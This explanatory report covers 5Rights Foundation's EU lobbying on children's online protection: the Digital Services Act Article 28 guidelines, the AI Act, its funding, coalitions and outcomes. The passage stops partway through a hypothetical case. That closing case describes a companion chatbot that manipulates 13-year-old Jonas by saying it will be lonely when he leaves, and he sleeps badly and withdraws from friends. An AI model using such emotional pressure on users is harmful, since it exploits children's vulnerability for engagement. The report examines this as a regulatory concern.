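# 5Rights Foundation's European Union advocacy on the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the protection of minors

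## 5Rights in Brussels: who it is, what it wants and how it works

5Rights Foundation is a children's digital rights charity with its registered office in London and a sister organisation in Brussels. It lobbies governments to make companies practise age-appropriate design, which means shaping a digital service to suit the rights, needs and developing abilities of the children likely to use it. It defines children as everyone under 18. In the European Union it has campaigned on the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, whose Article 28 obliges online platforms to protect minors. It has also campaigned on European rules for age-appropriate design, the subject of the EU KIDS Act proposed in September 2026.

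### Origins, people and money

The film-maker Beeban Kidron started 5Rights as a campaign in 2012, after investigating technology's impact on children. According to 5Rights Foundation's *About us*, the name refers to the rights that the group wants companies to respect online: privacy, safety, development, agency and participation. The campaign became a company in March 2018 and a registered charity two months later. Kidron, who sits in the House of Lords without a party affiliation, chaired it until June 2025, when she became honorary president. Her successor is Sir Peter Wanless, who had led the British child protection charity NSPCC for 11 years (5Rights Foundation, 2025).

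Leanda Barrington-Leach, the executive director, and Manon Letouche, the head of EU affairs, speak for the organisation in Brussels. A separate Belgian non-profit, 5Rights–EU, has its own board under Mie Oehlenschläger and an address on the Square de Meeûs. The whole operation is small, with 10 employees in the year to March 2024 according to the Charity Commission's *5Rights Foundation* entry, although the staff page now lists nearly thirty names, including interns, consultants and researchers.

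5Rights' annual income has ranged from £1.15 million to £2.03 million since 2021 and was £1.81 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. Nearly all of it comes from grants. Under the policy on its *Transparency* page, 5Rights refuses money and in-kind donations from technology companies and their philanthropic arms. The donor lists on that page all include the Oak Foundation, and the recent ones also include the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body.

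5Rights joined the EU Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU law and policy, on 12 January 2021 under the number 373653640889-82. LobbyFacts' *5Rights Foundation* page, which republishes register data, shows the entry as it stood in April 2024. For the year from April 2022 to March 2023, the organisation declared a total budget of €1,724,239, which covers its work worldwide. The Oak Foundation gave €643,500, Luminate €387,300 and the Omidyar Network €287,500, together about three quarters of the total. Non-commercial bodies have not had to declare lobbying costs since September 2021, and 5Rights declared none. It declared three people working on EU affairs, one full time and two part time, equivalent to two full-time posts.

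The same entry lists nine meetings with the private offices of European commissioners between February 2021 and October 2023. Three were with the office of Thierry Breton, then responsible for the internal market, and two with that of Margrethe Vestager, then responsible for digital policy. Nine is a minimum, because the Commission does not routinely publish meetings with lower-level staff. 5Rights' resources are modest by Brussels standards. The technology sector's spending on EU lobbying reached €73 million in 2026, according to a study by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory publicised by Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament. NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' offices fell from 22% in the first von der Leyen Commission to 16%, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026).

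### The argument

5Rights starts from existing law. Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), a child is anyone below 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets the age of majority earlier. Every EU member state is a party to the Convention. Article 24 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires public authorities and private institutions to treat a child's best interests as "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The official explanation of that article, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 24* page, cites the Convention as its basis. The inclusion of private institutions is useful to 5Rights because its targets are companies. The age of 18 is also useful because it covers teenagers whom many services treat as adults, and one child told 5Rights, "Online I cannot be a child – only an underage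 adult."

Neither of these texts deals with the internet. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention, addressed the subject in March 2021, after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. 5Rights cites the resulting document, *General comment No. 25* (2021), more consistently than any other. In it, the Committee observed that the digital environment "was not originally designed for children" and asked states to make the child's best interests a primary consideration in that environment's regulation, design and management.

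5Rights helped to prepare and promote the general comment it appeals to, though the document still carries the authority of the UN body that adopted it. The Committee took the children's quotations in it from a consultation report on the 5Rights website. The group's steering committee then wrote a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, 5Rights Foundation's *Explanatory Notes* (2021), in the month the comment was published. In January 2024 Mikiko Otani, a member and former chair of the UN Committee, joined the charity's board.

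The Committee wrote that companies can contribute to violence against children through the design and operation of their services, even when they are not directly involved in the act. It listed several commercial practices that may violate children's rights, including advertising features that steer a child towards more extreme content and automated notifications that interrupt sleep. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025), its evidence to a British parliamentary committee, 5Rights gave the similar example of Snapchat, which offers its MyAI chatbot alongside a "quick add" feature that encourages children to add contacts, including adults, with very little friction.

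If a service's design causes harm, warning parents or teaching online safety in schools does not change the design, but the provider can. 5Rights therefore wants the law to place duties on providers, and it objects to rules that rely on parents to supervise or on children to protect themselves. "I don't think it is our responsibility to protect our own data", says Alana, 11, on the charity's website. The charity's registered objects, though, include education in digital literacy and skills. This reasoning is strongest for things that a company alone controls, such as default settings or the use of personal data. Where another user does the harm, design is one of several causes, and a duty on the provider can only be part of the remedy.

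The argument also has a legal gap, which explains why the group needs Brussels. The general comment consists of recommendations to states, which don't bind companies until a legislature acts. The Committee asks states to require companies to meet the highest standards of privacy and safety, and to prohibit by law the profiling of children for commercial purposes, meaning the automated use of their data to infer what they are like or predict what they will do. Not all of the general comment supports tighter rules, and a critic of strict age limits can quote it as readily as 5Rights can. The Committee wants any restriction on children's freedom of expression to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and it asks states to respect children's "evolving capacities", their gradual growth in competence and independence.

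### Tools common to every campaign

5Rights classifies online risks to children using a typology that the researchers Sonia Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova set out in 2021. Content risks come from what a child sees, such as violent or sexual material. Contact risks come from people who approach the child, such as an adult seeking to exploit them. Conduct risks come from how children behave towards each other, as in bullying. Contract risks arise when a child becomes party to a bad commercial deal, through gambling features or the harvesting of data. A cross-cutting risk falls under two or more of these categories. The Committee used the same four terms in its general comment. The typology helps a lobbyist widen the discussion, because a law that deals only with illegal content leaves out most of these risks, and contract risks in particular come from the business model itself.

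The child rights impact assessment turns the typology into a procedure. A provider identifies how its service affects children's rights, weighs the risks, and documents how it will reduce them, ideally before any child uses the service. The Committee asked states to require businesses to carry out these assessments and disclose the results to the public. Without disclosure, outsiders cannot check an assessment. 5Rights has also worked on the method with the Dutch interior ministry, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2024* (2024).

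Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The user may declare a date of birth, software may estimate age from a face or from behaviour, or the provider may check an identity document. The term doesn't imply what the provider should do with the result, which may be to close the service to a child or to offer the child a safer version. Stronger checks usually need more personal data, which brings two of the five rights, safety and privacy, into conflict. The Committee said that age-based systems should collect no more data than necessary and that mandatory identity verification may interfere unlawfully with children's privacy. 5Rights accepts age assurance under conditions and worked on a technical standard for it with the engineers' association IEEE, which was also one of 5Rights' funders.

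All these ideas came together in the United Kingdom before they reached Brussels. In 2018 Kidron introduced the Age Appropriate Design Code, a data protection law that requires online services to give under-18s heightened privacy suited to their age and stage of development. ITU's *Baroness Beeban Kidron* profile credits the code with prompting companies to redesign their products. Ireland's data protection authority published comparable principles in December 2021, and a Californian bill followed. In April 2022 Elizabeth Denham, who had been responsible for the code as the UK's Information Commissioner, joined the 5Rights board, and 5Rights Foundation (2022) presented her appointment as a step towards spreading the model. In Europe the group has promoted the model through legislation and through technical standards, by supporting an agreement on age-appropriate design at the European standards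 bodies CEN and CENELEC. The British code is limited as a template because it governs what companies do with personal data, whereas much of what 5Rights asks of the EU concerns features and content.

### From proposal to enforcement

An EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle their own position and amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. For some laws, the Commission later issues guidelines on how companies should comply. Enforcement varies by law. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission shares it with national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators. They meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which produced the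 *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

5Rights works at each of these stages. During the negotiations on the AI Act, it proposed amendments to the legal text. Once the Digital Services Act had passed, it turned to the guidelines. In February 2024, days before the act became fully applicable, it published a position paper, *A High Level of Privacy, Safety & Security for Minors* (2024), as a baseline for the Commission's guidelines. The group supplements such papers with joint letters to show officials that a demand has support beyond one small charity. Its *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026) marked five years of the UN text.

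Its main ally among NGOs is Eurochild, a network with 200 members in 42 countries. 5Rights is a member, and Eurochild's secretary general wrote a foreword to the 2024 paper. The Child Rights Intergroup, a cross-party group of more than 85 members of the European Parliament who work with children's organisations, contributed another. This tie gives 5Rights access to people who write the law. Brando Benifei, co-chair of the Intergroup, was one of the two members who steered the AI Act through Parliament. In December 2024, on a panel that Barrington-Leach moderated, he recalled that the act's provisions on children were missing at first and had to be added through amendments, according to Digital Watch's *WS #172 Regulating AI and Emerging Risks for Children's Rights* (2024).

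5Rights uses research as evidence for its papers. It runs a permanent centre, Digital Futures for Children, with the London School of Economics. Livingstone, who co-wrote the risk typology, directs it. The centre audited five generative AI tools used in British schools and found, among other things, that one of them, Magic School AI, enabled tracking cookies from advertisers of pornography sites for users as young as 12. Such findings are specific enough for a regulator to check. But 5Rights is a campaigning organisation and lists the centre's director among its own staff, which is relevant when it cites the centre's work as academic support.

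5Rights gives itself much of the credit for children's protections in EU law. Its trustees reported in 2024 that it had ensured that EU laws reflected children's rights, above all the Digital Services Act. Its statement on the later guidelines, headed *Final DSA guidelines deliver historic win for children's rights online*, said they came "after years of 5Rights advocacy". In their foreword to the 2024 5Rights paper, the Intergroup's leaders wrote that Parliament had substantially strengthened the act's provisions for children, notably through the Intergroup's own work, and welcomed the paper as a contribution to what came next. Both accounts come from interested parties, and both are compatible with 5Rights having been one of several advocates asking for the same thing.

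## The Digital Services Act: Article 28 and its guidelines on minors

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, sets out what online services must do about illegal content, advertising, manipulative design and other risks to their users. Article 28, its main provision on children, is short and general, so 5Rights has put much of its effort into the guidelines that explain how platforms should comply.

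### What Article 28 requires

Article 28 applies to online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public, such as social networks and video-sharing sites. Paragraph 1 requires platforms "accessible to minors" to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. Paragraph 2 bans advertising based on profiling when the provider is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Under paragraph 3, providers do not have to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Paragraph 4 allows the Commission to issue guidelines on paragraph 1.

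A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, describes a platform as accessible to minors if its terms permit them to use it, if it is directed at them or used mainly by them, or if the provider otherwise knows that some of its users are minors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) add that an adults-only rule does not take a platform out of scope unless effective measures keep minors out. A pornography site that relies on its terms alone to exclude minors therefore counts as accessible to them. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

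The advertising ban in the second paragraph of Article 28 applies only when a platform is sufficiently certain that a user is a minor, but under the third paragraph platforms need not collect the data that would provide that certainty. A platform that never checks ages may therefore fall outside the ban. The general duty in the first paragraph applies to the whole service as soon as the platform is accessible to minors, whether or not the platform is certain of any user's age.

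The Commission's original proposal of December 2020 had no article on minors. It dealt with children's rights mainly by requiring very large platforms to consider them, among other fundamental rights, when assessing the risks of their services. Parliament's negotiating position of January 2022 added a ban on using minors' data to target advertising. The Child Rights Intergroup credited Parliament with strengthening provisions including the duty of privacy, safety and security "across all online platforms". The 2020 proposal would have given children on smaller platforms much less protection.

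### The February 2024 baseline

In its baseline report, 5Rights Foundation tried to define Article 28's phrase "a high level" before the Commission did. It took most of its standards from codes and recommendations by the Swedish, French, Irish, Dutch and British authorities, among others, and argued that Article 28 should require at least what these authorities already asked for.

5Rights interpreted the accessibility test broadly. It considered a platform accessible to minors if its terms do not restrict it to adults, as is the case for most services that children use. It also counted adults-only platforms that appeal to children, resemble services popular with them or advertise to them. 5Rights incorrectly listed search engines among online platforms, although the act treats them separately, and wrote that the act mandates guidelines, although Article 28 only permits them.

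On age assurance, 5Rights gave providers a choice. They can protect every user to the standard that children need, in which case they don't have to know anyone's age. If they offer a service that is unsuitable for children, they should keep children out by appropriate and proportionate means. 5Rights wanted any method of age assurance to:

- collect only the data needed to establish age, keep that data secure and comply with data protection law
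- be proportionate to the risk of the service or feature
- be effective, and not rely solely on what users declare about themselves
- be accessible to all users and understandable to children, with an explanation of how it works
- allow users to challenge a wrong result
- leave children free to use services and information to which they have a right.

For services that children use, 5Rights proposed high-privacy settings by default, including private profiles, unless the provider could show a compelling reason for a different setting in light of the child's best interests. 5Rights also said that providers should collect the minimum of data, ask the child to activate each optional use separately, and never reuse the data for advertising. Profiling, location tracking, the microphone and the camera should be off by default, and the last three should switch off again after each use. Parental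 controls could supplement these protections, with a visible signal to the child whenever a parent is monitoring. Providers should make complaint tools prominent and tell children what is happening to their complaints.

The most ambitious part concerned dark patterns, interface designs that distort users' choices. Article 25 of the act already bans them. 5Rights applied the term to persuasive design more generally, including autoplay, endless scrolling, push notifications and popularity counts. It also asked providers to turn off recommender systems, which choose and rank what a user sees, by default for minors. Extending the term this way is legally debatable, because an endless feed does not mislead anyone in the way a deceptive consent button does. Article 28 is a firmer basis for the demand, since it concerns the child's safety, whether or not the child's choice was free.

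### From coalition letters to final guidelines

In October 2024, 26 organisations and 13 individual experts signed a condensed version of these demands, 5Rights Foundation's *On the European Commission's guidelines on DSA Article 28(1)*. They also asked companies and national authorities to make specific staff responsible for minors. Five of the experts belonged to the special group working on an EU code of conduct for age-appropriate design. One of them, the Leiden law professor Simone van der Hof, co-wrote a research report on age assurance that the Commission later cited in its guidelines.

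The Commission published its draft guidelines on 13 May 2025, after consulting children, platform providers, civil society and academics (Lacourt, 2025, *European Commission draft guidelines on protection of minors online*). The draft, *Commission guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), was open for comment until 10 June. 5Rights responded in June in a joint statement with 28 signatories, Eurochild's *Not just users, but rights holders*. The signatories strongly supported the draft and asked for more detail, above all on AI chatbots, which they thought it did not sufficiently address. Slightly fewer than 28 of the signatories were independent of one another, because 5Rights' research centre, Digital Futures for Children, and Mie Oehlenschläger of 5Rights–EU signed separately from 5Rights.

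The European Commission published the final guidelines on 14 July 2025 and called them a milestone (*Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors*, 2025). The table compares their main passages with what 5Rights and its allies had requested.

| Subject and paragraphs | Request | Final guidelines | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk review (19–22) | A child rights impact assessment; clear benchmarks for "high" and "medium" risk; outside oversight | Providers review their own risks at least yearly, involve children, publish the outcomes and consider independent review | Partial |
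| Age assurance (25–35) | Proportionate, privacy-preserving methods that can also support age-appropriate design | Providers first assess whether less far-reaching measures would suffice; age checks cannot replace other protections | Close |
| Default settings (57) | High privacy; private profiles; location, camera and microphone off | Eleven groups of minimum settings, including all of these | Close |
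| AI tools (61) | Separate measures on chatbots, including a ban on human-like features | Risk assessment first, no automatic activation, warnings and an opt-out; no ban on human-like features | Partial |
| Recommender systems (65–66) | Off by default (2024); a version without profiling by default (2025) | Providers assess whether to offer a version without profiling and whether to make it the default | Weak |

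The Commission went further than the 2024 baseline on default settings and self-declaration. 5Rights would have let a provider depart from the default settings for a compelling reason, but the Commission set a minimum for all minors, subject to the general principle that measures must be proportionate. 5Rights opposed relying on self-declaration alone, and the Commission ruled it out as an appropriate method of age assurance under Article 28.

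5Rights' clearest defeat was on recommender systems. Between 2024 and 2025, it reduced its request from no recommendations by default to recommendations without profiling, but the Commission still left the decision to providers. The Commission did adopt other limits. Recommender systems should not use data about a minor's activity off the platform, and they should give priority to preferences the minor has expressed, such as chosen topics. They should use inferred signals, such as viewing time, only after the provider has assessed whether this is in the minor's best interests.

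5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) states that the risk review "serves as" a child rights impact assessment. The Commission wrote only that existing tools for such assessments "can support" the review, so a provider may follow the guidelines without using one.

5Rights also wrote that the AI provisions had become much stronger since the draft and reflected concerns it had raised with others. *Protection of minors on online platforms*, a comparison of the two versions by the law firm A&L Goodbody, which had no stake in that claim, confirms that the restrictions on AI features were among the additions. The timing is consistent with influence by the coalition, but the Commission also made changes the June statement had not requested. The draft had asked providers to "consider" publishing the outcomes of their risk reviews, and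 the final version recommends publishing them. The coalition proposed a review of the guidelines after two years, and the Commission promised one within 12 months.

The footnotes provide more direct evidence that work connected to 5Rights reached the drafters. The Commission cited a paper on children's best interests by Digital Futures for Children, and it repeatedly cited the CEN-CENELEC agreement on age-appropriate design that 5Rights had supported. The citations do not show that any clause would have been different without 5Rights, because the Commission also cited the national codes from which 5Rights had drawn its standards.

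### A 14-year-old's new account

Suppose Ana, who is 14, joins a video-sharing platform that has a minimum age of 13 and that its provider has rated as medium risk for minors. Asking for her date of birth is not enough. The Commission considers age estimation appropriate here if an independent third party carries it out or independent auditors have checked the system. Ana should have a choice of methods and a way to complain about a wrong result. This matters at her age because a small error would place her below 13. The Commission's examples of poor practice include a platform for over-13s whose age estimates can be wrong by two years in either direction.

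Her account starts as private. Only people she has accepted can see her videos, comment on them or message her, and nobody can download them or see what she likes. Location, contact synchronisation, camera and microphone are off. She has to turn on the camera and microphone to film, and the platform should turn them off again when her session ends. Autoplay, live streaming, like counts, streaks, read receipts and filters linked to poor body image are also off. Push notifications start off too, and must stay off when she should be asleep, even if she enables them for the rest of the day.

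During registration Ana chooses topics that interest her, and these choices should shape her feed, which should not scroll indefinitely. She can ask why the platform recommended a particular video, and she can reset the feed completely. If the platform has an AI chatbot, it should not appear among her suggested contacts, and she should be able to opt out of it. The advertising ban in Article 28, which is binding law unlike the rest of this description, also applies because the provider now has good reason to believe she is a minor.

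Ana can relax many of the settings, for one session or permanently. The platform should warn her of the consequences, remind her of them periodically and make the changes easy to undo. Whatever she chooses, strangers should never be able to find or contact her easily, and the platform should never suggest her account to adults.

### Criticisms and replies

A 17-year-old would begin with the same minimum settings as Ana. 5Rights criticised the guidelines for giving little guidance on the different needs of children under 18, and the Commission did not add the annex on age-appropriate design that the coalition had requested. The Commission did tell providers to give minors more control as they mature and to consider stricter settings for younger ones, and it referred them to a table of developmental stages in the Dutch children's code. This approach leaves room for very different services,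 but it also means two platforms can treat the same child differently and both believe they are following the guidelines.

The second criticism is that companies have to judge what is in a child's best interests, although earlier research had shown that they interpret the idea to suit themselves. A footnote to the guidelines supports 5Rights here, because in it the Commission wrote that competent authorities, not companies, should carry out formal best-interests determinations. Yet a provider that wants to rank videos by viewing time has to assess the minor's best interests itself. As a safeguard, providers should give regulators the whole risk review and publish its outcomes. Regulators can then correct a self-serving judgement, but only after the feature has reached children.

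5Rights also objected to a passage that endorses age verification where EU or national law sets a minimum age for certain services, including "specifically defined categories of online social media services". It feared that countries would adopt different limits. A&L Goodbody found that the passage was new in the final version and probably reflected the debate in several member states about age limits for social media. The Commission responds that national rules must comply with EU law, and it reminds governments in a footnote of their duty to notify draft technical rules. Notification allows the Commission to object to a particular law, but it does not produce a common minimum age.

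In comments on the draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together data protection authorities, praised the Commission's "very clear and practical recommendations". Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which explain how the act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, set firmer limits. The EDPB accepted that Article 28 can justify processing personal data if the provider demonstrates that this is necessary and proportionate. But it told platforms to avoid methods that unambiguously identify users online, and not to store a user's age or age range permanently on the basis of Article 28 alone.

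The Commission had already responded to part of this concern by recommending "double-blind" verification, in which the platform learns only whether the user meets the age threshold and the verifier does not learn which service the user is visiting. Storage is harder to settle. The Commission allows platforms to keep a user's age group and wants them to use age information to adapt the service. To keep the protections on Ana's account, a platform has to store some information about her age, and the EDPB's position implies that it needs a further legal basis to do so.

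Of the 33 contributions to the EDPB's consultation, 18 came from companies and business associations, which focused on practical implementation, including age assurance, automated decisions and restrictions on advertising. The five NGOs wanted stricter data protection, particularly on profiling and minors, and clear limits on surveillance technologies, according to the EDPB's summary (2026). 5Rights shares the NGOs' position on profiling, but its support for age assurance means accepting some of the data processing that worries privacy advocates.

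### Legal force and enforcement

The guidelines do not create new obligations. When the Commission adopted them, it limited its own discretion by declaring that it would apply them when enforcing Article 28. National Digital Services Coordinators "may also draw inspiration" from them, which is a much weaker commitment. Following every recommendation does not guarantee compliance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 28 authoritatively. A platform could therefore reject a recommendation and argue that it achieves the same level of protection in another way, although it would be arguing against the Commission's published benchmark.

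By late 2026 the Commission had opened proceedings against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook over the effects of algorithms and addictive design on minors, as it noted in a response to Parliament (European Commission, 2026). It had also opened proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos, partly because they lacked effective age verification. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the act.

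In the summer the Commission made further findings, objecting to similar features on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). On 24 July ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026) reported a finding that TikTok had let adults view minors' accounts. In BNN Bloomberg's *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said this had exposed children to cyberbullying, unwanted contact and predatory behaviour. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The European Commission's (2026) round-up of that month's news listed TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach".

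After a preliminary finding, the company can inspect the European Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. Only then can the Commission issue a non-compliance decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission set out these steps in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements.

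These cases are also imperfect evidence about Article 28. A finding that concerns minors may not rest on it, because very large platforms have separate duties under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to children. The cases are even weaker evidence of 5Rights' influence. The July finding on TikTok involved private profiles for children, a protection the charity had requested in 2024, but this does not show that 5Rights prompted the investigation.

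The Commission's review of the guidelines was due by July 2026, and its outcome is unclear. 5Rights had called it a crucial opportunity to assess how well the guidelines work and to close gaps. The review also affects adults-only platforms, which the Commission had temporarily allowed to use age estimation where suitable verification was not yet available. This transitional period was to end no later than the first review, though the Commission could adjust it to the roll-out of the EU's own age verification app.

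## The AI Act: what 5Rights asked for and what the law says

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by the purpose their provider intends. 5Rights wanted lawmakers to consider instead whether children were likely to use a system or be affected by it, because children use many digital products that companies did not design for them.

### The Act's tiers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, imposes heavier duties where the risk is greater and bans some practices outright. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans took effect on 2 February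 2025.

High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones, and their providers must manage risks, check their data, document the system and allow human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a toy, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The education entries in Annex III cover deciding on admissions, evaluating what pupils learn, choosing the level of education a person receives and detecting cheating in tests. They don't cover every use of AI in education, such as a chatbot that only explains fractions, although Nomisha Kurian, an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, wrote in her assessment of the act that it treats all such uses as high-risk.

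Under Article 6(3), a provider can still declare a listed system not to be high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that providers have an incentive to seek a lower classification, because their obligations depend on it. A further tier carries only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine and marking AI-generated content. The act imposes no specific obligations on most other systems.

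### The 2021 papers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That August, 5Rights Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act Feedback on European Commission proposal COM/2021/206 final* (2021) praised three of the proposal's provisions and asked lawmakers to keep them. A recital cited General comment No. 25, Article 5 banned the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, and Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to consider whether children were likely to access them or be affected by them.

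It also asked them to define a child as anyone under 18, name children in the Article 5 ban, and treat every AI system likely to be accessed by children or to affect them as high-risk. It wanted providers, rather than child users, to bear the main responsibility for safe use and to record users' age ranges when monitoring systems after launch. 5Rights warned that the proposal contained no means of enforcing the bans. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) shared its concern about enforcement and found that some provisions might be largely ineffective, but they considered it sensible to set different rules for different levels of risk.

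5Rights turned these points into amendments in December, in 5Rights Foundation's *Children's Rights and AI Oversight* (2021). If an authority had sufficient reason to think that a system exploited children's vulnerabilities or violated their rights, even unintentionally, it would have a duty to investigate. The operator would have to prove that it complied with the act and give investigators access to staff, internal messages, code and data. The investigation would follow four steps devised by Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University:

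1. Investigators establish the system's goals, including what problem its designers set out to solve and how their aims changed, from interviews, emails and meeting notes.
2. They examine the data inputs, including which variables and datasets the designers chose or rejected.
3. They study the model, above all what it optimises for and how it weights its inputs, by analysing code and running tests.
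4. They assess the outcomes for users and society, and how the company itself judges them.

Harm is likely to appear first at the fourth step, and investigators then work backwards to find its cause. The model's strength is that it compares a company's public explanation with its internal documents, but it is expensive because each investigation needs social scientists as well as computer scientists. It also does not specify how much harm is unacceptable. 5Rights wanted the board of national AI authorities to set minimum standards in statutory guidance.

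### Narrower demands in the joint letters

On 9 May 2022 eight organisations and networks wrote to Parliament and the Council. Their letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Children's rights in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), kept the duty to investigate and the reversed burden of proof but softened the demand for high-risk status. It asked that providers of any system likely to interact with or affect children carry out a child rights impact assessment, which need not involve the full high-risk procedure. The signatories warned that protecting children only from systems "intended" for them would exclude the vast majority of the systems they encounter.

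A year later the coalition accepted much of that limit. On 14 June 2023, the day the trilogues began, it published Eurochild's *AI Act trilogues*. *AI Act trilogues* asked negotiators to add to Annex III only systems intended to shape children's education or their "cognitive and emotional development", and to state explicitly that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects children.

The trilogues opened on the day of this letter, so the dates do not support the lawyer Stephan Dreyer's claim that it brought children back into trilogues that were already well advanced. Dreyer (2025), in *The AI Act, its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments*, also wrote that more than 2,000 organisations signed the letter, when eight signed on behalf of a coalition of that size. The German children's organisation Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, which later signed a letter alongside 5Rights,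 commissioned his report. Dreyer is less positive about the campaign's outcome, finding that negotiators deleted several explicit references to children or replaced them with general terms such as "vulnerable groups".

### Demands and legal text

The table compares 5Rights' main requests with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) and the act as adopted in 2024.

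| Request | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference to General comment No. 25 | Recital 28 | Recital 48 | Proposed from the start |
| Define "child" as anyone under 18 | No definition | No general definition; Article 9(9) refers to persons under 18 | Added in part |
| Name children in the exploitation ban | Article 5(1)(b) covers groups vulnerable due to age | Article 5(1)(b) still refers to age, not children | Refused |
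| Keep children in risk management for high-risk systems | Article 9(8): systems children are likely to access or be affected by | Article 9(9): systems likely, given their intended purpose, to affect under-18s adversely | Proposed from the start, then narrowed |
| High-risk status for all systems likely to interact with children or affect them | A list of uses | A longer list of uses | Refused |
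| A duty to investigate on behalf of children | Authorities must evaluate a system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk | The same, with particular attention to vulnerable groups | Added in part |
| Burden of proof on the operator | Absent | Absent as a general rule | Refused |

The Commission had proposed to ban AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities "in order to" distort behaviour, and 5Rights kept those words in its own amendment. The adopted version covers systems that have this "objective, or the effect", so an authority does not have to prove what the company intended. On this point the law is stricter than 5Rights' text. But the harm must now be "significant", a threshold that neither the Commission nor 5Rights had proposed.

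Article 9(9) is a similar compromise. It names the age of 18, as 5Rights wanted, but adds the words "in view of its intended purpose" and drops the question of whether children are likely to access the system. 5Rights had specifically praised that question in 2021.

Kurian wrote that early drafts of the act lacked its recognition of children and suggested that policymakers had responded to advocates. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, later gave a similar account. 5Rights' feedback of August 2021 contradicts both accounts, because it quotes the recital on children's rights from the Commission's original text. 5Rights may have lobbied the Commission before then, but its amendments could not have added that recital.

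### Should every system that reaches children be high-risk?

5Rights' demand would have reached far beyond social media. Dreyer lists search engines, translation tools, image filters and video game characters among the AI systems that children use, and systems used in benefit decisions among those that affect them indirectly. 5Rights tried to limit the category by defining "likely" as more probable than not, based on a system's appeal to children and any measures to keep them out. That test is workable for a small website, but a service with millions of users almost certainly has some children among them, and 5Rights did not specify how many would be enough to meet it.

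In its proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. A large platform could easily afford this for one system, but it runs many, and the developer of a free children's game might have no revenue to pay for it.

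The Commission argued that such burdens were proportionate only where a system was likely to pose high risks. With a list, providers also know before launch which rules apply, as they do under the EU product safety law on which the act is modelled. The Commission can extend the list, and must consider age among other factors when it does. But it can add uses only within the areas Annex III already covers. If a new kind of product harms children in some other area, Parliament and the Council have to change the law to cover it.

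Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the act as overregulation that already demands too much of high-risk systems. Lawmakers adopted neither 5Rights' original amendment nor its 2022 compromise, but the compromise is easier to defend against this objection, because a child rights impact assessment would have identified dangerous systems without subjecting every translation tool to the full procedure.

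### A companion chatbot and a 13-year-old

Suppose 13-year-old Jonas talks to a companion app every night. The app's terms restrict it to adults, but it never checks ages, and its cartoon characters appeal to teenagers. When he tries to leave, the character he talks to writes that it will be lonely without him. He sleeps badly and begins to avoid his friends.

Under the adopted act, the provider must make sure Jonas knows he is talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under a recital, providers should take account of users' age when informing them, but only if the system is intended for users of that age, and this provider will reply that its app is not. Companionship is not on the high-risk list in Annex III, but the app could still be high-risk if it reads his emotions from his voice, because the list includes emotion recognition based on biometric data.

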